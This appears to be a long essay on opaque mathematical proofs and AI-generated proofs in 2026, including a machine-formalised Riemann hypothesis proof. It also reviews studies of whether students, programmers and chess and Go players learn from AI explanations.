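Some mathematicians are still looking for a proof that doesn't need a computer. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) counts four attempts in ten years that used gauge theory, a set of ideas from physics. It uses such methods to prove that the Birkhoff diamond is reducible, and suggests that they might shorten the list of 633 configurations enough for people to work through it. So far it has done this for one configuration, which Birkhoff had already proved reducible by hand. Mikkel Thorup, another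 of the researchers behind the 2026 proof, jokes about a "four-colour disease", the belief that such a simple statement must have a simple proof, and guesses that at least 1,000 mathematicians have caught it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026), some experts still suggest that a short proof exists, though nobody has shown whether one does.

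### What became of other opaque proofs

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on the proof for about four years, then reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales organised a formal proof to settle the matter, and his team finished it in 2014. Yu and Jia describe how a few hundred printed pages became about half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps.

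The formal proof removed the doubt, but it didn't explain why the grocers' arrangement is best. The nearest thing to an explanation came from work in higher dimensions. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing is densest in eight dimensions, in a paper of little more than 20 pages, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues did the same in 24 dimensions. Both proofs construct a function that sets an upper limit on the density of any packing, and that limit exactly matches the density of a known packing. The same type of limit isn't tight enough in three dimensions, so it can't replace Hales's argument.

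Of the computer proofs, the one for the Erdős discrepancy problem has had the best outcome. The problem concerns sequences of +1s and −1s. For a given step size, such as 3, one adds up the 3rd, 6th, 9th terms and so on, stopping at any point. Paul Erdős asked whether an infinite sequence can keep all such totals, for every step size, between −*C* and *C* for some fixed number *C*. The smallest case, *C* = 1, is easy to work out by hand.

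For *C* = 1, the sequence cannot go past 11 terms. For any step size, the total after an even number of terms must be 0, so the first two terms in the list must have opposite signs, and so must the next two. Suppose the 1st term is +1. Then the 2nd is −1 and the 4th is +1 (step sizes 1 and 2). The 3rd must be the opposite of the 4th, so it is −1, which makes the 6th +1. The 5th is then −1, the 10th +1 and the 9th −1. Step size 6 now requires the 12th term to be −1, since the 6th is +1, but step size 3 requires it to be +1, since the 9th is −1. If the sequence starts with −1, all the signs reverse and the same contradiction follows.

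For *C* = 2, Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer in 2014 to find a sequence of 1,160 terms that works and to prove that no sequence of 1,161 terms does. The proof was about 13 gigabytes, and nobody could read it. In September 2015 Terence Tao proved that the totals eventually exceed every *C*, in an ordinary paper that specialists could follow. He used a public collaboration's earlier work on the problem and new results by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł about sequences that respect multiplication.

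Tao didn't find his proof by studying the 13-gigabyte computer proof, although this is sometimes cited as a case in which an explanation followed a computer proof. His proof came about a year and a half later. It explains something more general, which most mathematicians find more interesting, but not why the limit for *C* = 2 is 1,160.

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, and according to Yu and Jia it takes two days to recheck on a computing cluster. In September 2025 Yu and Jia still cited it as a leading example of a proof that nobody can read, and no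 conceptual proof had replaced it by then.

In a 2023 preprint, Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira used conceptual methods to prove a related result. They showed that however one colours the positive integers with finitely many colours, some Pythagorean triple has two members of the same colour. Their theorem covers any finite number of colours, while the computer proof covers only two, but it guarantees that two members match rather than all three, and it doesn't explain the number 7,825. There may be no explanation of 7,825 beyond the results of checking the cases.

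The formal check of Peter Scholze's theorem, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, had a different outcome. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* reports that Scholze worked out the proof in his head over five days in July 2019. He finished it with a hangover because he didn't think he could rebuild it the following week. He doubted the proof because it had many interacting parts, and in December 2020 he posted a challenge on Kevin Buzzard's blog to check it formally. By 29 May 2021, Commelin and about a dozen other mathematicians had confirmed the part he doubted most.

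In a follow-up post that June, Scholze admitted that when he set the challenge he hadn't understood why his argument worked, or why it had to use a more arithmetical system instead of the real numbers. The team had to formalise Gordan's lemma, a fact about whole-number points in cones, which Bhavik Mehta spent a week coding. Seeing how much of this geometry the proof needed, Scholze realised that its key step turns a problem about shapes with dents, over the real numbers, into one about shapes without dents, over the integers.

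Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's library, thinks this is typical of formalising by hand. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), he argues that people can rarely just copy a published proof into Lean. They first have to rethink the definitions, because the published version may be too narrow, may obscure the idea with calculation, or may repeat an argument without showing the common pattern. If he is right, people gain the understanding from that rethinking.

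| Opaque proof | What people understood later | How they came to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Large maps are full of reducible configurations, but not why four colours are enough | A further computer-assisted proof, 2026 |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998 | Why certain packings are densest in 8 and 24 dimensions, but not in 3 | A different method, 2016 |
| Discrepancy problem for *C* = 2, 2014 | Why no *C* works, but not why the limit is 1,160 terms | A different method, 2015 |
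| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | Why two members of some triple always match, but not why the limit is 7,824 | A different method, 2023 |
| Scholze's theorem, 2019 | What the key step does | Formalising the proof by hand, 2021 |

In the four cases that depended on a computer, mathematicians never found the explanation by reading the computer's output. They developed new ideas, often for a related problem, and usually the original question still had only its opaque proof. Scholze's theorem is the one case where the explanation came from the proof itself, which already contained a human idea that its author was there to recognise. These five famous examples are not a fair sample, since mathematicians tend to remember the most extreme proofs and the neatest later ones, but they give little support to the assumption that an explanation will turn up if people simply wait.

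The computer proofs of 1976 and 2016 may be a poor guide to AI proofs, however, because they went through cases, and a list of cases need not contain any idea for people to extract. An AI system that connects two areas of number theory has used something more like Scholze's argument, even if it writes the argument down badly. Whether people can recover the idea then depends on how much the write-up obscures it.

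### Whether some theorems have only long proofs

Some opaque proofs may be impossible to shorten. Yu and Jia raise this possibility by citing the speed-up theorem, which Kurt Gödel announced in 1936. By this theorem, some statements provable in one logical system have vastly shorter proofs in a stronger one. The difference in length can exceed any amount that a program could calculate from the length of the shorter proof.

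A well-known example of how this can happen uses a consistent system *S* that can do ordinary arithmetic. In *S*, we can write a sentence that means "this sentence has no proof in *S* with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

1. Suppose *S* had such a short proof. The sentence would then be false, and *S* could confirm that it was false by examining the proof. *S* would contradict itself.
2. Since *S* is consistent, it has no such proof, and the sentence is true.
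3. *S* can prove the sentence, because there are only finitely many shorter proofs to rule out, one by one.
4. But any proof in *S* has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Those four steps are a short proof that the sentence is true. They are short because they assume that *S* is consistent, which Gödel had shown *S* can't prove. Adding that assumption to *S* as an axiom gives a stronger system in which the sentence has a short proof.

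People also can't calculate from a statement's length how long a proof it will need. If they could, a program could decide whether any statement had a proof by trying every candidate up to that length, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. So whichever proof system people use, some short statements need enormously long proofs.

Yu and Jia think it plausible that AI systems are now producing these nearly incompressible proofs. The theorem doesn't support that, because it guarantees only that statements with such proofs exist. It doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis, or anything else people care about, is one of them. The sentence about 10¹⁰⁰ symbols was constructed to have no short proof. Harvey Friedman has found examples about finite trees that look more like ordinary mathematics, but they have short proofs in the system mathematicians normally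 use and need enormous ones only in weaker systems.

The length of a first proof is also weak evidence of how short a proof can be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and his argument had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Similarly, the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples shows only that 200 terabytes are enough. But a particular theorem may have no short proof, and a short proof can be as unhelpful as the single Lean command that checks all 16 calculator numbers.

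### Digesting the AI proofs of 2026

AI systems seem to write proofs in a style that is harder to digest. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book. About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13 per cent in the standard English edition. The models tended to build an argument up from these foundations where Euclid would take a single step by citing a theorem he had already proved.

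The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs' citations by dividing the number they share by the number of distinct citations across the two. If one proof cites three results, the other cites five, and two are the same, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. Repeated proofs by the same model averaged about 0.68, while model and human proofs averaged about 0.37. The model's style is therefore fairly consistent, and a second system might learn to translate its proofs into a more human style. In most cases, though, the model had followed Euclid's argument and only added steps he left unstated. Those steps make a proof longer but not necessarily harder to understand, and the study didn't test how well readers understood the proofs.

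Even clear proofs take time to absorb. Tao expects mathematics to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", with verified proofs appearing faster than people can write them up, referee them or work them into textbooks. He adds that this matters for AI too, because today's models learned from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries organizing.

One of the year's first big results came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about unit distances. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. Erdős believed that as the number of points grows, the number of pairs can't grow much faster than in carefully chosen grids. The counterexample is a family of arrangements in which it does. It doesn't show which arrangements are best, but people can study how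 these arrangements differ from the grids, as well as the argument itself. De Toffoli and Duede nevertheless list it among the AI results that, in their view, have left many mathematicians deeply unhappy.

OpenAI's October papers took readers much more work. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She thinks OpenAI failed to do this, because it spread 372 results over 719 files with poor attribution and proofs that are "fiendishly hard to parse". She also thinks experts would soon have found similar results, with or without AI, and would have written them up properly. Nobody can check that claim for 372 results at once, but her complaint about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because other people had less reason to explain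 the results once OpenAI had published them.

Volunteers have taken on some of the work of making AI proofs understandable. On 24 October, *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited anyone from students to professors to help improve the papers, which it described as sometimes difficult to understand and incomplete in their citations. It also asked for experts to review each subject area. The project directly tests whether a community will work to understand AI proofs without being paid or promoted for it. It is too early to tell, and volunteers are likely to begin with the papers they already find interesting.

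Tao has proposed a more focused exercise. In October several manuscripts appeared that ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of certain relatives of the zeta function. Tao published a sketch of one argument on the 19th. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) suggested comparing all the manuscripts and digestions by applying each to one old problem.

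The problem concerns number systems that include the square root of −*d*. In the one for *d* = 5, the number 6 has two factorisations, 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Gauss found nine values of *d* for which factorisation is always unique (1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163) and believed there were no others. Kurt Heegner proved this in 1952. Before that, mathematicians knew only that there was at most one more, and didn't know how big it might be. Dorian Goldfeld showed in 1976, without Heegner's method, that a tenth value could be no larger than *e*⁷⁰⁰⁰, a number with 3,041 digits. Joseph Oesterlé later lowered this limit to *e*⁵⁵, or about 8 × 10²³.

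Each new argument against Landau–Siegel zeros should also give a limit on the tenth value, and a lower limit means a stronger argument. Working out these limits is tedious, so Tao wants people to have AI do it. The results would help mathematicians see what each arrangement of the ideas is good for, which is part of finding what he calls the right proof. The exercise can be seen as testing whether the written argument can be adapted, much as a test of understanding checks whether a person can adapt it. If an AI system does all the adapting, though, the exercise doesn't show whether any person could have done so.

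### How far people have got with the Riemann proof

Volunteers began trying to shorten Alpöge's 17 million lines almost immediately. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that they used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorems didn't use. This removed at most 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

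Luke Sernau's team at Anthropic reduced the proof to 76,000 lines by rewriting it with Claude instead of pruning it. A 12-core computer can build this compact edition in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. The team also made a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with a clearer structure, a navigation guide, and extensive comments. Both editions prove the same theorems as the original, and Rubinstein reports that the compact one passed checks by six different kernels.

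The rewrite appeared on 25 November, five days after the original. It shows that the first version's length was mostly an accident of how it was written. It also supports the view that a second system can clean up an answer later, though here both systems came from the same company, and its researchers worked intensely on the rewrite for several days because the theorem was so famous.

Jay estimates that a prose version of the compact edition would need fewer than 1,300 pages, by scaling down Alpöge's joking figure of 250,000 pages according to the number of lines. Starting from 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither estimate is very reliable, because Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to use as few lines as possible, so each line may take longer to explain.

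A shorter proof is useful to readers only if someone can find a plan in it. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and sums it up in three stages:

1. A long piece of arithmetic, using the chains of theta lifts, sets a limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The limit applies in one direction only, so the sums may fall far below their expected value but can't rise far above it. It holds throughout stretches of the number line that run from some number *Y* to *Y*³ᐟ², for values of *Y* as large as one likes.
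2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line at 1/2 would make the primes fluctuate too strongly to respect this limit, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about that line, so there are none to the left of it either, apart from the well-understood ones.

Number theorists already know the second and third stages well. The difficulty is in the limit in the first stage. Lean has checked the later stages separately, with the limit as an assumption, so a specialist can now study them without reading the rest of the proof.

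Rubinstein's prose guide goes furthest into the first stage. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a 164-page version came out on 21 November, followed by a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two other estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright, and works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

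So within two days people had a readable account of how the theorem follows from the new inequality, but after two weeks they still had none of why the inequality holds. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Many people want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about it.

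Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses give readers trying to understand the proof a definite list to work through. The complete proof has already passed the kernels' checks, so they can be confident that the inequality holds while they look for the reason. Appel and Haken's readers had no such list of ideas to recover and could only work through more cases. If number theorists can prove the thirteen hypotheses in terms they recognise, the Riemann hypothesis will have gone from verified to understood much faster than the four-colour theorem, which is still not understood after fifty years.

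## Whether people learn from what AI gives them

Number theorists can read the compact edition of Alpöge's proof and Rubinstein's guide, but they still have to learn from them. Some people want models to explain their own answers, and others would leave the explaining to a second system. Both groups assume that readers will understand more afterwards. Researchers have begun to test this assumption, mostly on students and programmers.

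The key result in these tests is how well people do later without AI. Shintani (2026) calls this the "capability residual" in *AI to Learn 2.0* and notes that researchers need a comparison group to show that AI caused it.

### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran it to find out whether GPT-4 could improve people's performance and still let them learn, and they report it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

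Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints without revealing the answer and drew on guidance from teachers. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with students without AI | Test score, compared with students without AI |
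|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Students who had used GPT Base scored about a sixth lower on the test, on average, than students without AI. Many GPT Base users had asked it for answers they could have worked out themselves.

Students who used GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as students working alone, but had learned no more by the time of the test. Its hints prevented the harm that GPT Base caused. Both chatbots would have looked like excellent teachers if judged only by practice scores.

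Students had the chatbots for only four sessions, so the trial can't show what a year with either would do. GPT-4 also got many of the practice problems wrong, which a current model probably wouldn't. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' guidance, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two features.

### A physics tutor at Harvard

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Gregory Kestin and colleagues report a much better result with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson in class and one with an AI tutor. Half had the tutor for the first lesson and half for the second, so a difference in ability between the halves couldn't explain the result. The average test score was 4.4 after a lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after a class, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Students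 also reported feeling more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

The classes were a demanding comparison for the AI tutor because Kestin doesn't give traditional lectures. His students work on problems together while he gives them feedback, and he explains the material after they have struggled with it. KQED reports that he gave the AI tutor the same activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for class. He also instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

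However, the trial compared two whole ways of studying. Students with the tutor worked alone at their own pace, and no group worked alone with the same notes but without AI. Some of the benefit may have come from pausing and going back, which a good textbook also allows. Students took the tests soon after the lessons, so the scores don't measure how much they remembered by the end of term. The trial does show that an AI tutor can introduce a topic very well if an expert teacher has prepared what it says. It gives much less reason to expect the same from a chatbot that students open on their own.

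### Programmers and a new library

Anthropic's trial is closer to how people use AI at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what code does and apply the library's ideas.

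The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 per cent, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which probably gave them useful practice. The AI group missed this practice and saved little time. They took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance, although four people without AI failed to finish the second task.

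The study had only 26 people in each group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the scores are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about one point to about seven. Participants were also paid a flat fee, told to work as fast as possible, and quizzed right after the tasks. Someone who expects to use a library for years has more reason to stop and learn it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

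| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

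The people who asked for explanations did far better than those who didn't, though both groups had the same assistant. This suggests that a model's ability to explain does little for users who only want the task done. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who ask about concepts may learn quickly anyway. Even the people who asked for explanations mostly scored about the same as the programmers with no AI. The exception was two people who averaged 86 per cent.

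Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of that group used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter warnings, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. A test of what people can do without AI needs similar supervision. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist Deming (2026) describes a course at Brown University in which students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam for which they were not supposed to use AI. They averaged 49 per cent on the supervised final, even though many students had dropped the course to avoid that exam.

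### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

For Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (10 November 2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 studies of AI in education that could test cause and effect. The 52 include the Turkish trial but not the Harvard or Anthropic trials, so most of this evidence is separate from the results above. The table shows six of the trials listed in the review.

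| Participants | What they did with AI | Comparison | How the AI group did on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,997 US students in grades 6–8 | Got hints and explanations while practising maths | The same practice without AI | No better overall on a delayed test |
| 1,423 students in grades 7–8 in Sierra Leone | Worked in pairs with Google's Gemini for eight weeks, towards goals their teachers set | Usual lessons | 0.258 standard deviations higher |
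| 211 US undergraduates | Studied an unfamiliar technical topic | Ordinary resources | Higher, both immediately and a week later |
| 85 Brazilian business students | Prepared a presentation | Ordinary resources | Lower, 45 days later |
| 344 English students aged 14–15 | Studied two texts with a chatbot | Taking notes | Lower for comprehension and memory |
| 155 US students of discrete mathematics | Got feedback on their written proofs | No AI feedback | No different in the exam, despite better homework |

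A gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google helped run that trial of its own product, and teachers also led discussions, so the students weren't learning from AI alone.

The Brazilian students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. They may have learned less because they spent less time on the material. But in ordinary life people use AI mainly to save time, so a trial that made both groups study for the same amount of time would miss part of AI's effect on learning.

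Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help people learn when they use it to understand new material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use has consistent effects. Among the 211 undergraduates, those who used AI mainly for explanations also kept more of their gains in writing than those who used it to draft essays. The students chose how to use AI, as participants did in Anthropic's trial.

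It is less clear how a model should explain. In a newer trial in the review, with 199 US college students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The students who got hints put in more effort and felt more independent. The test scores are evidence against holding back the answer, which had seemed reasonable after the Turkish trial. A smaller trial, with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, tested answers without explanations more directly. Students performed better when a chatbot gave its reasoning step by step than when it gave only the solution, but they used the chatbot for just an hour.

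The review also covers data from an online maths platform where students could choose for themselves whether to use AI. Researchers compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on word problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from 80 per cent correct to about 75 per cent. This wasn't a randomised trial, but it covers 3.2 million attempts by students who didn't know anyone would study them.

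Deming is more optimistic about the evidence as a whole. He judged that 49 of the 75 studies he read had broadly positive results, 16 had mixed or null results and 10 had negative ones. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, so he looked separately at 14 studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Nine of those (64 per cent) were positive, compared with 65 per cent of the full set. That is reassuring, but 14 studies are too few to rule out a serious bias. In a much larger set of registered studies, the positive share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 87 per cent.

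Other evidence also suggests being wary of combining studies in this field. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports an audit of 39 papers that each combine many studies of AI in education into one estimate. All of them found that AI helps, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Walker and colleagues were more selective, but they relied mainly on preprints and had a language model do the first round of screening, which may have discarded good studies. They also found no evidence on whether gains last. The follow-up tests on which AI users did better came within about a week.

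In nearly all of these trials, teachers already understood the material and could say what a good explanation would include. Nobody can do that yet for the main inequality in Alpöge's proof, and the people who hope to learn it are experts. Chess and Go offer better evidence about this situation, because AI systems have played both better than any person for years.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

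Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have and teach them to some of the world's best players.

The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it also examines lines of play that it rejects. The researchers searched for a direction in the space of those numbers that consistently separated the chosen lines from the rejected ones. Such a direction might correspond to a familiar idea, such as king safety, or to something that has no name.

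They then kept only the concepts that were new and could be taught. They counted a concept as new if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games. To test whether it could be taught, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't have the concept and trained it on example positions. They kept the concept if this version then chose better moves in other positions where the same idea applied.

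Finally, they worked with four grandmasters, in three stages:

1. Each player looked at positions that illustrated several concepts and chose a move.
2. The player saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and lines for those positions, with no explanation in words.
3. The player chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four players chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others. The researchers had used new positions, so the players couldn't have just remembered the answers.

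This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only four players. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who spent the middle stage on ordinary puzzles, so the players might have improved just by getting used to the task. They might also have noticed that AlphaZero often chose strange moves and started looking for them, without grasping when each was good. Researchers could test for this by mixing in positions where the strange move is a mistake. The scores also can't show whether the players used the ideas in their own games months later.

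Still, the method is directly relevant to opaque answers. The researchers found an idea in AlphaZero, checked that a weaker learner could pick it up, and left the grandmasters to work out the reasons for themselves. They didn't ask AlphaZero for an explanation, and it couldn't have given one.

### Go after AlphaGo

Far more people took part in what amounts to a natural experiment in Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played the program's choice. By this measure, the quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and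 these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

In a separate analysis of 749,190 moves, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that players made fewer and smaller errors once they had a strong program to study with. They improved most early in the game, which makes it harder to say what they had learned, because players can memorise an AI's openings without understanding them. But opponents eventually leave the memorised line, and then players have to find their own moves.

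All the professionals had access to AI, so there was no comparison group, and other changes in how they trained may have contributed. Timing provides some evidence about the cause. In an earlier study, Shin and two co-authors concluded that players learned mainly after open-source programs let them see how an AI evaluated different moves, rather than just from watching AlphaGo's moves. If so, even experts learned fairly little from an answer alone, and improved mainly when they could check what would have happened if they had played somewhere else.

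One Go player has shown that a person can learn an idea that an AI found. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and it found a way to win by surrounding one of KataGo's groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who worked with them, studied the method, and in 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against a strong program without computer help. He could use the method partly because it was simple enough to describe.

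Programming contests offer evidence about experts outside board games. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) searched competitors' practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick repairs. Among recent competitors who reached the ICPC, a major university contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted furthest in this direction tended to do better without AI. But as Yao points out, people who let AI do their practice for them may never have qualified, so the result can't show how AI affected everyone who used it.

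### Feeling that one has understood

People are poor judges of how much they have learned, so relying on what they report is risky. In the Turkish trial, students who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and students who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test. The English students in the Stanford review preferred the chatbot to taking notes and found it more helpful, even though they learned least when they used it alone. The programmers were more realistic, and those who had used AI reported learning less.

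People overestimated how well they understood things before there were chatbots. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was much weaker for other types of knowledge, such as the plots of films or how to bake biscuits.

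Part of their explanation is that people mistake what they can work out with the object in front of them for what they remember. Someone who can see the parts of a lock can usually reconstruct how it works, and takes this for knowing it. An AI system that is always available could lead people to make the same mistake on a much larger scale. In 2015 Matthew Fisher and colleagues found a similar effect with search engines. People who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics they hadn't looked up.

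A reader may similarly agree with an AI's explanation of the calculator numbers while reading it, but be unable to say where 37 comes from once it is off the screen.

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, extended the idea to whole fields of research in *Nature* in 2024. They warned that scientists could produce more while understanding less. A researcher whose AI model predicts results accurately may believe they understand the phenomenon when they only have predictions. Messeri and Crockett describe two other illusions, which could arise, for example, if psychologists replaced human volunteers with language models because the models are quick and cheap. The psychologists may gradually ask only questions that a model can answer, yet believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing. They may also think the model has no point of view, although it reflects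 the people whose writing it learned from.

They argue from earlier work in psychology and philosophy and didn't study scientists using AI, so their article doesn't show how common these illusions are. The illusions also seem unlikely in the case that prompted much of this debate, since nobody who opened Alpöge's 17 million lines came away thinking they understood the Riemann hypothesis. A smooth explanation is more likely to mislead people than an unreadable proof, because readers can easily follow each sentence and wrongly think they understand the whole. If a developer trained a model to write explanations that readers rated highly, the model could give readers a feeling of understanding more reliably than it helped them understand.

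### A reason to become an expert

The trials measure what people learn while working on a task, but people also have to want to learn. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that help from AI makes people give up sooner and do worse on their own. Timothy Gowers worries about a similar effect over whole careers.

In his post on the Leiden Declaration, Gowers imagines that AI systems have solved a great many problems and formalised the solutions, and that a language model can explain any of them in whatever detail a reader wants. He doesn't consider this very hypothetical, since models are often good at explaining already. He then asks whether mathematicians should resist this future, and if so why. He could accept theorems no longer being named after people, just as most stars aren't.

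He worries more that people will lose the motive to become experts, which would be a slow version of the pandemic he imagined among mathematicians. Almost all of the growing literature would then be like the areas of mathematics that exist today only in old papers that nobody reads.

Gowers discusses the explaining machine and the loss of motive in separate parts of the post and doesn't claim that one causes the other, but the two are plausibly linked. Mathematicians now study a subject for years partly because they can't otherwise follow or use its results. If a model could explain any result at the level of whoever asked, people would have less need to prepare. Even if every explanation worked, fewer people each decade might know enough to ask a deep question. Better explanations might therefore not be enough to preserve understanding, because improving them would weaken this reason for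 becoming an expert.

Chess and Go give some hope, since people still train for years to play games that machines play far better. But they play against other people, in front of audiences who care which person wins. Some still lose heart. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. A mathematician who learns a subject in order to solve its problems may feel the same, and doesn't have the alternative of competing against other people in tournaments. Gowers has twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve, at the first attempt, a problem that he liked and had thought hard about. He found this strange and not very pleasant, though he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved.

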